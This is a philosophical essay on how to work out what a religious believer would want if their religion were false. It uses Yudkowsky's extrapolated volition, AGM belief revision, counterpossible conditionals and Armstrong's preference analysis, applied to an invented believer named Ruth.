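# What a devout person would want if their religion were false

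## The puzzle, an example and the basic terms

People often want something because of a belief, and sometimes the belief is false. A helper then has to choose between what they ask for and what they would have asked for without the mistake. When the mistake is small, the second choice is so natural that hardly anyone notices making it. An entry on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a discussion site, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is only lemonade, so the helper brings that.

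A religion is a much bigger belief than one about a refrigerator. According to the essay *The religion problem in AI alignment*, over 80% of living people are religious to some degree, and believers often think their most important goals and norms come from God, from prophets or from their religion. What would such a person want if the religion were false? The question draws on decision theory, the philosophy of religion and theories of what is good for a person. Asking it does not commit anyone to the view that some actual religion is false.

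### Fred and the two boxes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) described a case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in which Fred wants a diamond, and exactly one of two boxes, A and B, holds one. Fred guesses that it is in A and asks for A, but the helper knows that it is in B.

The helper could tell Fred, or open both boxes in front of him, or hand him B, or quietly move the diamond into A, or let him take the wrong box so that he guesses more carefully next time. What Yudkowsky rejects is the reply that Fred chose A and got A, so there is no problem. He gives four descriptions of the problem:

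1. Fred is disappointed when he opens A, and would have been happier opening B.
2. If Fred takes A, he will predictably look back and wish he had taken B. If he takes B, he will be satisfied with his choice.
3. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and chose A only because he guessed that A was that box.
4. If Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen B.

All four point to box B in Fred's case, so it hardly matters which one the helper has in mind, but they are different claims. Disappointment is a feeling and regret is a later judgement, and Fred can have neither until he finds out. The description "the box containing the diamond" concerns what he wishes for now. The last claim concerns a choice he would have made in a situation that never arose.

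Yudkowsky calls what Fred asks for his decision. What Fred wants in the sense that points to B he calls Fred's volition. Extrapolation is the work of getting from one to the other: working out what a person would want if specified things about them, such as their information, were better. In Fred's case the step is so short that people skip it and simply say that Fred wants box B. (The paper's larger proposal, that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes of all humankind extrapolated together, is a separate matter, and Fred's case does not need it.)

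### Muddle, spread and distance

Later in the same paper, Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition "muddled" in this case.

The muddle arises only if Fred behaves in all of these ways. If he were certain of A but willing to add, "if I'm wrong, give me the other one", the helper would have an instruction for the case of error, however unlikely Fred thought it. If he wouldn't mind an empty box, he would have no complaint for the helper to prevent. The difficult Fred gives no guidance for the case in which he is wrong, but would still object if he were wrong and nobody had prepared for it.

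The paper uses three measures: muddle, spread and distance. Muddle covers self-contradiction and inconsistency, as when a person would not want a banana tomorrow if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that the person will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too laborious to compute. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree once the wish was explained. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the answer would look obvious. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous. Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected something better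 to replace them, but they are useful for describing what has gone wrong in a particular case.

The same person can score very differently on different questions. In another passage, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what program he would write for one. He would need years of education first. The spread is large because different possible Freds would then write different programs. The distance is large too, because they would have rejected so many of the islands' beliefs that Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. But today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip.

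A person with inconsistent preferences can also still be helped. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later version of the proposal, Yudkowsky considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits those choices. A helper could still offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person takes, explain the inconsistency and ask again, or leave the toppings alone and make sure nobody has poisoned the pizza.

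### Ruth

Ruth is an invented believer. Her faith has no name here, so that nobody's opinion of a particular religion can settle the matter in advance. She has six wishes:

- She wants to refuse a life-saving medical treatment, because her faith forbids it.
- She wants to give a tenth of her income to her congregation.
- She hopes to praise God for ever.
- She wants her children to stay in the faith.
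- She wants to care for her sick neighbours.
- Above all, she wants to do what God wants.

Ruth is not guessing about her religion, as Fred was about the boxes. If someone asks what she would want if it were false, she may answer that it isn't, and she may think it disloyal to say more. In this she resembles the difficult Fred. Whether she is muddled in the way he is depends on whether she would be indignant to discover that her religion was false, which would be her equivalent of opening an empty box. It is not clear that she would ever discover this, because if her religion is false and death is simply the end, she will never find out.

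The philosopher John Hick used this asymmetry. In a parable that Peped's *Extract 4* (2012) reprints, two men travel the only road there is, which neither has travelled before. One believes that it leads to the Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. Both will see the City if it exists, but if it doesn't, there may be nobody left at the end to notice. Hick concluded that experience after death could verify the existence of the Christian God, and that no experience in this life could conclusively disprove it. *Eschatological Falsification* (2008) uses Hick's own assumptions to dispute his further claim that God's existence is therefore not falsifiable. A person who woke after death to something quite unlike what the faith had promised would have evidence of a mistake, but Ruth could also be wrong in ways that she would never have a chance to discover.

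The descriptions that agreed about Fred lead to different conclusions about Ruth. Suppose she refuses the treatment, dies at forty, and never learns that her religion was false, so she feels no disappointment or regret. Someone who thinks only those feelings count should conclude that nothing went wrong for her. Many people will think something did, because she lost decades with her children to obey a command that nobody had given. To say so, they need one of the other two descriptions, either what her wish was really for or what she would have chosen if she had known.

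Appealing to what Ruth's wish was really for also has a problem. This approach worked for Fred because there was a diamond, so the helper could look for the box that fitted the description "the box containing the diamond". Ruth's strongest wish, to do what God wants, has the same form. But if her religion is false because there is no God, no course of action fits the description, just as no box would have fitted Fred's if both had been empty.

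Fred's mistake also affected only one choice, and correcting it would leave everything else about him as it was. Most of Ruth's wishes are connected to her religion and to each other, so changing one may alter what she would want about the rest. These wishes are also central to her life. Kraay's *Invitation to the Axiology of Theism* quotes a Protestant formula from the Westminster standards, on which the "chief end" of human beings is to glorify God and enjoy him for ever. A believer who accepts something like this would lose the purpose of her other plans, as well as one of her hopes, if her religion were false.

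It is also unclear who would be answering. Ruth grew up in her faith. She learned from it what kindness requires and what she should be ashamed of, and it gave her most of her friends. If we imagine her as she is now but without the belief, she still has a believer's habits and affections but has lost her reasons for some of them. If we imagine instead that she never believed, we are imagining a woman with a different upbringing, and we may learn little about Ruth's wishes from hers. Kraay raises a more radical version of the problem, starting with the atheist. If having a God-given purpose is essential to being the person one is, then an atheist who imagines a world made by God is imagining a world in which he does not exist. The same reasoning, applied in reverse, implies that Ruth would not exist in any world in which her religion is false. Kraay notes that even then, one could compare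 the people in the two worlds without assuming that they are the same people.

### The mirror question

An atheist can face the reverse question of what he would want if a religion, such as Ruth's, were true. He might say that he would worship, that he would go on exactly as before, or that he would object to God's conduct. Or he might refuse to answer because he finds the supposition silly.

Any method applied to Ruth must apply equally to him. If her refusal to entertain the supposition counts as stubbornness, so does his. If his wish to spend Sundays hiking deserves consideration when we suppose that God commands otherwise, then her wish to spend them in prayer deserves it when we suppose that no God exists. This rule is easy to break without noticing, because each side tends to see its own wishes as what people want when they think clearly.

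Yudkowsky's paper includes a test of this kind. He imagines devout al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligent AI and fear getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist working on the same project. One proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and carry it out. Another replies that an atheist would never take that advice, and that they need advice strong enough to get a person out of a fundamental error he doesn't know he is making, since they might be making one themselves. Yudkowsky then asks what advice he would give the al-Qaeda programmers, and says that he follows it himself. The exercise rules out any method that a person would recommend only for use on other people, though it doesn't produce a method by itself.

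This question is easy to confuse with two that Kahane (2011) asks in *Should We Want God to Exist?*: whether God's existence would be a good thing and whether we should hope for it. Many atheists wish there were a God, but others don't. The dialogue *On Preferring that God Not Exist (or that God Exist)* quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "I hope there is no God!", and a character called William agrees, partly because he values his privacy. These are preferences about which world is actual, and they don't settle what William would want to do if God did exist. He might decide to obey God while resenting the loss of privacy. Similarly, Ruth's hope that her religion is true doesn't settle what she would want if it were false.

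### Credence, means and considered values

Credence is how strongly a person believes something, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Fred's credence that the diamond is in A might be 0.6. That is enough to make him ask for A, but if the diamond is in B, he wants B, and he would even if his credence in A were 0.99. Ruth's credence in her religion is close to 1, which greatly affects what it makes sense for her to do now but doesn't settle what she would want if she were wrong.

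To want something as a means is to want it because of something else one expects it to bring. Fred wants box A as a means to the diamond. This differs from wanting a thing for itself, though a person can want the same thing in both ways. Ruth may sit with her sick neighbours because God commands it, because she can't bear to think of them alone, or for both reasons, without ever having had to work out how much each one matters.

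A wish can also outlast the belief that first inspired it. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred hopes to one day become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings exist only in the mythology of his islands. But Fred also thinks that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and his desire to be free of it keeps deepening after he learns that they are a myth. Fred is invented, so his case is no evidence of how often real believers' wishes survive in this way. It does show that "she wants it because of her religion" is too crude a reason for ruling out a wish.

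The same Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but in fact he hates Steve, and if he hated him less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This illustrates the last basic term, considered values, which are what a person cares about once their errors are corrected and they have reflected adequately, as opposed to what they ask for now. The later version of Yudkowsky's proposal lists three relevant improvements: knowing more facts, weighing more arguments, and having more self-knowledge and self-control. He admits that self-control raises the question of which part of a person should control which other part, a serious question for a believer with occasional doubts. In the closely related ideal-adviser theories of moral philosophy, an improved version of the person advises on what the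 actual person should want.

Considered values need not be secular, and Ruth's might be just as devout as her present wishes. If her religion is true, correcting her errors leaves her faith intact, and the atheist's values would have to change more than hers. The supposition that her religion is false removes it from her values, and reflection alone may never do so.

### The order of the steps

To answer the question for Ruth, we first have to say exactly what we are supposing. "Her religion is false" could mean that there is no God, or that there is a God whom her faith misdescribes, and she might want quite different things in the two cases. Only then can we sort her wishes into those that depend on the religion and those that don't. After that, we use credences and some arithmetic to find out what she would prefer among the options she really has.

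In all of this, the helper is modelling Ruth and need not tell her anything. Telling her that her religion is false would be a different act and would itself affect what she wants, so the helper has to keep the two separate. The helper must also choose a method of extrapolation. Methods differ over whether the helper imagines the person learning all the facts at once or in stages, alone or with others. The helper can check the result against what believers say when asked what they would want if their religion were false, and against what leavers, people who once held a religion and no longer do, went on to want.

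It makes sense to ask only at the end what the answer is good for, and whether it could ever count against what Ruth says she wants. A correct account of what she would want doesn't by itself entitle anyone to act on it. Yudkowsky himself thought that, between friends, Fred's disagreement settles the matter once he has heard the argument.

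## Saying what it means for the religion to be false

A religion makes many claims, and it is false as a whole if any one of them is false. Suppose Ruth's religion makes only three: that God exists, that God spoke to the founders of her faith, and that people live on after death. God can't have spoken without existing, so the three claims can be true or false in six combinations. Her religion is true in only one of these. "Her religion is false" covers the other five, including one that few people would think of, in which there is an afterlife but no God. Real creeds make far more than three claims, and each one adds more ways for the religion to be false.

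### Four ways for Ruth to be wrong

Ruth's religion could be false in at least four ways, and each needs a separate answer: there may be no God; there may be a God who never revealed anything to her faith; another religion may be true; or God may exist and have given her faith its commands, although death is the end. Her wishes about the treatment and the tithe depend heavily on which of these is meant.

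If there is no God, nobody issued the command against the treatment. Ruth would then want the treatment, unless she had some other reason to refuse, such as a dread of hospitals. It is less clear whether she would want to keep tithing. The tithe can't please God, but the congregation still spends money on visiting the sick and mending its roof. She might go on paying, pay less, or send the money elsewhere.

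If God exists but never revealed anything to Ruth's faith, the command is again a human invention. But God may still want things of Ruth, and her strongest wish is to do what God wants. She can no longer learn God's wishes from her religion, so she has to work them out from whatever she still believes about God's character. If she thinks that God loves her children, she may conclude that God would rather she lived. She then accepts the treatment, as she would if there were no God, but out of obedience. She might also decide that God wants her to be generous but doesn't mind whether she gives a tenth or which congregation receives it.

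Supposing that another religion is true doesn't settle what Ruth would want unless we specify which religion. One might permit the treatment and ask for more than a tenth. Another might forbid the treatment for its own reasons and regard her congregation as idolaters, in which case she would refuse the treatment and stop paying the tithe. If there were no God, she might instead accept the treatment and keep paying.

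On the last reading, the command still applies, because God really gave it. Ruth loses her hope of praising God for ever, and she gives up more by refusing the treatment, since the years she would lose are the only ones she would have had. She still refuses if she obeys simply because God commands it, but if she was exchanging a short life for an endless one, she no longer has a reason to refuse. The same distinction applies to the tithe.

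So a helper who reports that Ruth "would want the treatment if her religion were false" has picked a reading, probably the first, without saying so.

### What else has to go

Choosing a reading isn't enough, because Ruth's belief in God is connected to many of her other beliefs. If she supposes that there is no God but still believes that God answered her prayer last winter, she contradicts herself. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) developed a formal theory of how to remove a belief and what to remove with it. Philosophers call it AGM, after the three authors' initials.

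AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. Nobody really believes all the consequences of her beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took the set to contain what a person has committed herself to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. There are three operations. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes the sentence p. Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough to keep the set consistent. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two, with ¬p standing for "not p":

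K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

For Ruth, p might be "there is no God". She first stops believing that there is a God, which leaves her with no opinion, and then adds the belief that there isn't one.

The first step in AGM is the difficult one. It starts with the largest subsets of her beliefs that don't imply God's existence. There are usually several, because she can avoid the implication by giving up different beliefs. A selection function picks the best ones, and she keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

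Gärdenfors proposed giving up the least entrenched beliefs first, where one belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. In the formal definition, a belief q survives the removal of "there is a God" if "there is a God or q" is more entrenched than "there is a God". For example, let q be "my parents are honest". If Ruth keeps the belief "there is a God or my parents are honest" and then adds the belief that there is no God, it follows that her parents are honest.

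Kernels make it easier to see what she has to choose between. A kernel is a set of beliefs that implies the unwanted one, with nothing in it to spare. To get rid of the unwanted belief, a person has to drop at least one member of every kernel. Suppose that Ruth has these three for the existence of God:

- My parents told me that there is a God. What my parents told me about God is true.
- Scripture reports that God held back a flood. Whatever scripture reports happened.
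- I have felt a presence in prayer. That presence was God.

She needn't give up trust in her parents. She remembers what they told her, so the sensible belief to drop is that they were right about God. She can drop it without thinking that they lied or doubting what they told her about money or her grandmother. In the second kernel, she has to drop "whatever scripture reports happened", but that covers thousands of separate reports, and she can replace it with something narrower. The kings may still have reigned and the cities may still have fallen. The flood may even have stopped short of the town, though God didn't stop it. Likewise, she did feel a presence and it did comfort her, so she only has to drop the belief that it was God.

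The other readings make different beliefs false. If God exists but never spoke to the founders of her faith, Ruth has to give up the belief that they received a revelation, but she can still believe that she met God in prayer. The reading with a God and no afterlife may undermine scripture the most, though it looks the mildest. Ruth has to explain why a book containing God's real commands also contains a false promise of eternal life. Perhaps God deceived the founders, or perhaps they misheard. If they misheard the promise, they may also have misheard the ban on the treatment, so Ruth can be less sure that God commanded it.

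AGM's postulates don't determine which member of a kernel to drop, or even protect unrelated beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a revision rule that satisfies the postulates but, whenever the new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, discards everything except the new sentence and its consequences. If Ruth used that rule to accept that her religion is false, she would also lose her belief that she has children. Logicians have added relevance conditions to rule this out.

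When beliefs conflict, which one people give up depends on what kind of belief it is. Elio (1996), in *On the epistemic entrenchment of different types of knowledge expressed as conditionals*, gave people an if-then statement, a second statement and the conclusion that followed from the two. She then told them that the conclusion was false and asked which statement they no longer believed. How often they gave up the if-then statement depended on whether it expressed a cause, a definition or a promise. Her statements were about things like brakes and nitroglycerin, so the experiment is not evidence about religious believers. But "if scripture reports it, it happened" has the same if-then form. One believer may treat it as part of what "scripture" means, while another may treat it as a generalisation that has held up well so far and could give it up much more easily.

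The helper also needs to know which beliefs Ruth holds independently of her religion. The encyclopedia gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Similarly, Ruth and her sister may both think their parents wise, Ruth because of how they ran the farm and her sister only because they follow the true faith. If both suppose that the religion is false, Ruth will still trust her parents but her sister won't.

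The kernels show the least Ruth has to give up, but even she might reasonably lose more trust in her parents than that. According to AGM, a person should never give up a belief because of news that is compatible with what she believes. Goodman and Salow dispute this in *Belief revision normalized*. In their example, a bag holds either five red and five black balls or six red and four black, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. After enough draws, one more red ball gives her enough evidence to believe the bag has six red balls. If the next ball is black, she should go back to having no opinion, even though a black ball is compatible with the bag she believed in. Likewise, a serious error about God is compatible with Ruth's parents being good judges of most things, but it is still evidence against their judgement, and she might sensibly have second thoughts about their advice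 on raising children.

### When nobody says which reading

If the helper leaves "false" undefined, a believer who supposes that her religion is false is supposing that there is no God, or that God never spoke, or that there is no afterlife, and so on. The logician Hans Rott showed that under AGM's basic and supplementary postulates, revising by "A or B" has three possible outcomes: the person believes what she would on supposing A, what she would on supposing B, or only what those two have in common.

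In the geometrical version of AGM, a person who supposes something considers the nearest possibilities in which it is true. When a devout woman supposes that her religion is false, the nearest possibilities are probably ones where it is wrong only about a small detail. For example, the founders may have miscopied a number, so that God really asked for a twelfth of her income. She answers that she would want very nearly what she wants now, which is correct for the question as she understood it. The helper, who meant to ask what she would want if there were no God, writes down that her wish to refuse the treatment doesn't depend on her religion.

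Ruth might also give the same answer because she fails to take on the supposition that her religion is false. David Makinson described "screened revision", in which some core beliefs are immune and a person rejects any input that conflicts with them. If God's existence is a core belief for Ruth, she rejects the supposition and her beliefs don't change. When she says "I would still refuse", she is then saying what she wants given that her religion is true. Before relying on her answer, the helper should check that she has taken on the supposition, for instance by asking her who wrote the scriptures if her religion is false.

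### If God could not have failed to exist

Many theists hold that God exists necessarily. On this view, it is impossible for there to be no God, much as it is impossible for seven to be even. This creates a problem for any sentence beginning "If there were no God".

On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, such a sentence is true if its second part holds in all the possible worlds most similar to ours where its first part holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. If God exists necessarily, no possible world lacks God, so any second part trivially holds in all the worlds that do. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, compares this with an office that contains no zebras, where it is trivially true that all the zebras are wearing pants. Lewis imagined a person responding to an impossible supposition with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like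 would be true!" So if God exists necessarily, this account makes it true both that Ruth would want the treatment if there were no God and that she would refuse it.

The difficulty doesn't affect every reading. Most believers think God was free to speak or stay silent, so God could have existed without giving this revelation. An atheist asked to suppose that God exists also faces the difficulty. If "God" means a being that exists in every possible world if it exists in any, then either God exists and Ruth is supposing something impossible, or God doesn't exist and the atheist is. Since they disagree about which, neither can use the difficulty to excuse only themselves from answering.

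Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, replied that people reason well about things they consider impossible. He believes in proper classes, which are collections that aren't sets, and some mathematicians don't. If the truths of mathematics are necessary, one side believes something impossible. Yet each side can work out what would follow if the other were right, and has to do so to argue. Nolan also thinks that the metaphysical systems of Leibniz and Spinoza are both necessarily false, and that a historian of philosophy who couldn't tell them apart would be absurd. He proposes adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that different things can be true in different impossible worlds.

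Defenders of the standard account have to explain why some of these conditionals seem false, such as "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger". Timothy Williamson argues that people use a rule of thumb, treating "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" as incompatible whenever B and C are. This rule works for possible suppositions but fails for impossible ones. Since Hobbes obviously would not have ended world hunger, people reject the claim that he would have. Kocurek objects that this doesn't account for philosophers who know that the supposition is impossible, don't make the corresponding mistake about empty offices, and still judge some of these conditionals false.

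Nolan's argument makes it hard to believe that all answers about Ruth are equally good. But it doesn't produce the answer a helper needs, because someone still has to say which godless world is most similar to ours. Some theists hold that God keeps everything else in existence. On their view, if there were no God there would be nothing, and so no Ruth, no illness and no treatment. That conditional is informative and may be true, but it doesn't tell a helper what Ruth would want.

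Kocurek's survey draws a more helpful distinction between two readings of a conditional. A detective brings in Jones and Smith, then finds that Smith was abroad and that Jones is guilty. Asked why she brought in both, she says, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith." Her remark is true if it is about her evidence, but false if it is about what would have happened if Jones had stayed at home, because Smith would still have been abroad. The first reading, which concerns what follows from the evidence, is the epistemic reading.

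The helper's question about Ruth is epistemic. Ruth, her children and the hospital exist, so if it turns out that there is no God, they exist without one. A theist who thinks that a godless world would have been empty can accept this, just as the detective can accept that Smith was abroad. Barbara Vetter, another philosopher in the survey, holds that conditionals with impossible suppositions are informative on the epistemic reading and trivial on the other reading. So a person can agree with Lewis and still ask what Ruth would want.

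Belief revision offers a way to work out the answer. On a test that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a person accepts "if p, then q" when she would believe q after revising her beliefs by p. Gärdenfors proved that this test is inconsistent with other plausible postulates, and Levi's solution was to keep the test but leave conditionals out of the belief set. AGM requires only that p be free of logical contradiction, and "there is no God" meets that requirement even if God exists necessarily. If Ruth gives this supposition a credence of exactly zero, conditioning on it by the usual formula would mean dividing by zero, but the supposition still makes sense.

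### A world she has never pictured

Ruth may understand the words "there is no God" but have almost no picture of life in such a world. The little she has may come from sermons, in which people without God despair and neglect one another. If someone asks her today, she may say that without God she wouldn't care to live, so the treatment would be pointless. A year later, with a fuller picture, she might give the opposite answer without having learned anything about whether God exists.

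In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson study this kind of change, in which a person comes to consider a possibility that had never occurred to her. In their main example, someone is deciding whether to see a film that could be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. She may realise that the language could be easy or hard, which splits the possibilities she already had and is what they call refinement. Or she may realise that the film could be a drama, which adds a possibility she had left out and is what they call expansion. Ruth refines her picture when she first asks whether her congregation would go on meeting in a godless world. If she had only ever considered her own faith, its rivals and atheism, she expands it when somebody mentions a God who never spoke to anyone.

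It would be convenient if Ruth's existing opinions kept their proportions while the detail grew. A rule called Reverse Bayesianism requires this. For two incompatible simple propositions A and B that she already had in mind, the ratio of her credences should be the same before and after:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P gives her old credences and P⁺ her new ones. If she thought a German film twice as likely as a French one, she should still think so after remembering that dramas exist. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails when the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. You see your partner, who claimed to be working late, going into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend points out that they may be planning your birthday party. You had never thought of that, and an affair now seems less likely compared with an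 innocent friendship. Nothing in this is irrational.

Suppose Ruth thinks that in a godless world her neighbours would be four times as likely to abandon the sick as to go on caring for them. She has never considered that people might sit with the sick out of fondness alone. Once she does, the odds she gives may become even, or reverse. A helper therefore can't just add details to the godless world described in sermons and assume that Ruth's odds will stay the same.

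One response is to reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. Several have complained that there is no principled way to decide how much credence it deserves, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make good sense of a possibility she can't describe. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson replies that this is no reason to reject catch-alls, and uses them to treat all growth in awareness as drawing finer distinctions. Either way, a catch-all doesn't help much in working out what someone would want. Ruth could give a credence of 0.1 to "something else", but she couldn't say whether she would want the treatment in that case, because she has no idea what would be going on. So the helper has to describe a specific world and admit that the answer covers only that one.

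### Filling in the supposition

Before asking what Ruth would want, the helper should write down:

1. which of the religion's claims is false, and what is true instead;
2. whether the question is about what turns out to be so or about how things might have been (to help Ruth, it should be the former);
3. which ordinary facts stay as they are, including her illness, her family and what the congregation does with its money;
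4. what becomes of her trust in her parents, in scripture as history and in her own experience;
5. how much of this world she has pictured in any detail, and what remains blank.

For the first reading, we might suppose that there is no God and that death is the end. Ruth's children and her illness are just as she thinks, and the treatment would probably save her. Her parents were sincere but mistaken. Scripture is a human book with some real history in it, and the presence she felt in prayer was a feeling. The congregation still meets and still visits the sick. People who live without a religion have told Ruth how they bring up children and bury their dead, but she has no clear idea how she herself would spend a Sunday.

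## Separating wishes that depend on the religion from wishes that do not

Once the supposition is written down, the helper can identify Ruth's dependent wishes, which are those she would lose, or that would have no object, if her religion were false. Even if Ruth rejects the supposition, the helper can do much of the sorting by asking questions she can answer as a believer.

### Asking about a dispensation

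Many religions excuse people from some of their duties. The sick, for example, often don't have to fast. So the helper can ask Ruth to suppose that her religion is true and that God has excused her from the tithe, and then ask whether she would still want to give the money. If not, she wanted to tithe only because God asked her to. If she would still give something because the congregation visits the sick, she also has a reason that doesn't depend on the command.

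This question identifies wishes that are means to a religious end. Ruth's wish to refuse the treatment is probably one of these, because if God lifted the ban, she would be relieved and book an appointment.

Other wishes are held for their own sake, but are about something that wouldn't exist. Suppose Ruth thanks God every morning for her children, without trying to get anything by it. If there is no God, she may still wake up feeling grateful, but nothing she does could count as thanking God. Her hope of praising God forever has the same problem, and if death is the end, she also won't be there to do it.

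Ruth holds other wishes for their own sake. If she would still take soup to her sick neighbours after God told her she had done enough for them, she must care about the neighbours themselves. Many wishes depend only partly on her religion, and the helper has to divide these before sorting them. For example, Ruth might visit her neighbours every day because her faith requires it, though she would visit only twice a week out of fondness alone.

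The dispensation question takes away a command but leaves God in place, so it can't show what Ruth would want if she thought nothing was worth doing without God.

### God's will, whatever it is

Ruth's strongest wish, to do what God wants, is ambiguous. She might want to do God's will, whatever it turns out to be. Or she might want the particular things she believes God wills, such as honesty and care for the sick, and use "God's will" as a name for them. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto* (about the description) and the second *de re* (about the thing).

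A devout person may want to do whatever God commands, or may want to do something specific, such as feeding the poor, that God also happens to command. If God commanded something else instead, only the first wish would lead the person to do it. If there is no God, the person can still feed the poor, but the wish to do whatever God commands does not specify any action.

To find out whether Ruth wants something only because God wants it, the helper can ask what she would want if she discovered that God had wanted something different all along. If she would change course without regret, she wants God's will, whatever it is. If she would still want the original thing, or feel torn, she also wants that thing for its own sake.

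Suppose that she does want God's will, whatever it is, and that there is no God. Let U(a) be how much she wants an option a:

U(a) = w × G(a) + R(a)

Here G(a) is how well the option fits what God wants, w is the weight she gives to that, and R(a) covers everything else she cares about. Without God, G is the same for every option. We could say that she always fails to do God's will, because there isn't one, or that she always succeeds, because she never breaks a command. Either way, when we compare two options, the G terms cancel:

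U(a) − U(b) = R(a) − R(b)

So her strongest wish drops out and her other wishes decide.

Ruth may never have worked out R. A reader commenting on Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) considered someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure above every other concern, however large. Any two options nearly always differ at least slightly in their chance of displeasing God, and that difference settles her choice. Her lower priorities almost never decide anything, so she has had little reason to think about them. If we remove God, they decide everything. Ruth may know exactly how obedience compares with a long life but have no idea how much a long life is worth to her compared with a comfortable one.

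### Armstrong's attempt to take a wish apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought that a devout person's hope of praising God forever contained parts worth keeping even if there is no God or afterlife, although the wish seems to depend on both. In *Being wrong in ethics* (2019), he considers a believer who longs to be in heaven singing God's praises. He assumes atheism, which is his own view, and suggests that religious readers imagine the god of a religion they consider false.

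Armstrong finds the parts of the believer's wish by looking at what she associates with praising God, though he doesn't claim that she thinks of the wish as having parts. The parts are humility, holiness, ecstasy and gratitude, together with a change of identity that she hasn't noticed. He then checks each one.

The devout person would still want humility and the ecstatic feeling that praise gives her if her religion were false. She thinks humility is good and she enjoys the ecstasy, and neither reason depends on God existing.

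If a devout person is grateful only to God, Armstrong deletes her gratitude as an error. If she is grateful in general to whoever made her who she is, including parents and mentors, he keeps that general preference. Her only mistake, if the religion is false, was to apply it to someone who doesn't exist.

Holiness is more difficult because it isn't clear what the word refers to. She associates it with rituals, feelings of transcendence and spiritual experiences, so Armstrong suggests splitting it again. He also warns of a halo effect, in which "holiness" seems better than any of its parts, and would rely mainly on the parts. He would treat the appeal of the word itself as evidence that she enjoys feeling holy, but as much weaker evidence that she wants the world to contain holiness.

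Armstrong thinks the believer's main error is to imagine herself in heaven without realising how little of her current self would be there. Nobody alive today could enjoy singing praises for more than a few hours, so he assumes that she expects God's presence to transform her desires. But then her sense of humour, her favourite films and most of her other quirks would stop mattering.

He treats one of his own preferences the same way. He longs for a world in which people spontaneously help one another, and he notices that he has been assuming this would work as efficiently as markets do. When he drops that assumption, he still mildly wants such a world. He concludes that a preference isn't wrong in this sense if the person still has it after seeing the flaw.

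This may replace the believer's wish rather than recover it. Suppose a helper gives Ruth everything on Armstrong's list: a choir that moves her to tears, a job that keeps her humble, beautiful rituals and a chance to thank her parents. She would probably say that these are good things, but that she had hoped for God. Similarly, a widower's friends can provide some of the conversation and company at dinner that he misses, but they don't suppose that they have given him his wife back. The list also omits love of God, which a believer would very likely have put first.

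The treatment of the halo has a related problem. If Ruth values praising God more than the four parts put together, Armstrong's method discounts the extra value as a halo. That extra could equally be the value she places on God, and an outsider working from her associations can't tell which it is. This hardly affects the choice among things Ruth could have in a godless world, since she can't have God in any of them, but it becomes a serious problem if the helper goes on to claim that humility and good music were what she wanted all along.

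The point about identity doesn't depend on atheism, because if Ruth is overlooking how much heaven would change her, she is overlooking it even if her religion is true. It is also doubtful that believers overlook it. Paul told the Christians at Corinth, "We shall all be changed", and he meant it as good news. Someone can hope to stop being spiteful without being confused about who she is.

So Armstrong's list works better as a list of suggestions. Each part is something Ruth might want in a world without God, and the helper still has to check whether she does. Armstrong has a separate method for combining preferences, but it can't restore anything lost in the splitting.

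### Two old positions among believers

Ruth's care for her neighbours raises a different question, which is whether morality would still hold if there were no God. Believers have long disagreed about this.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625) that natural law would have some force even if there were no God, or if God took no interest in human affairs, although he thought nobody could grant either without the greatest wickedness. He shows that a devout person can reason from the supposition while finding it abhorrent. Grotius based natural law on the sociable nature of human beings, and it requires people to leave others' property alone, keep promises and make good any damage they cause. He also recognised other laws that bind people only because God chose to make them. The ban on Ruth's treatment seems to be one of these, whereas helping the sick is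 much closer to his natural law.

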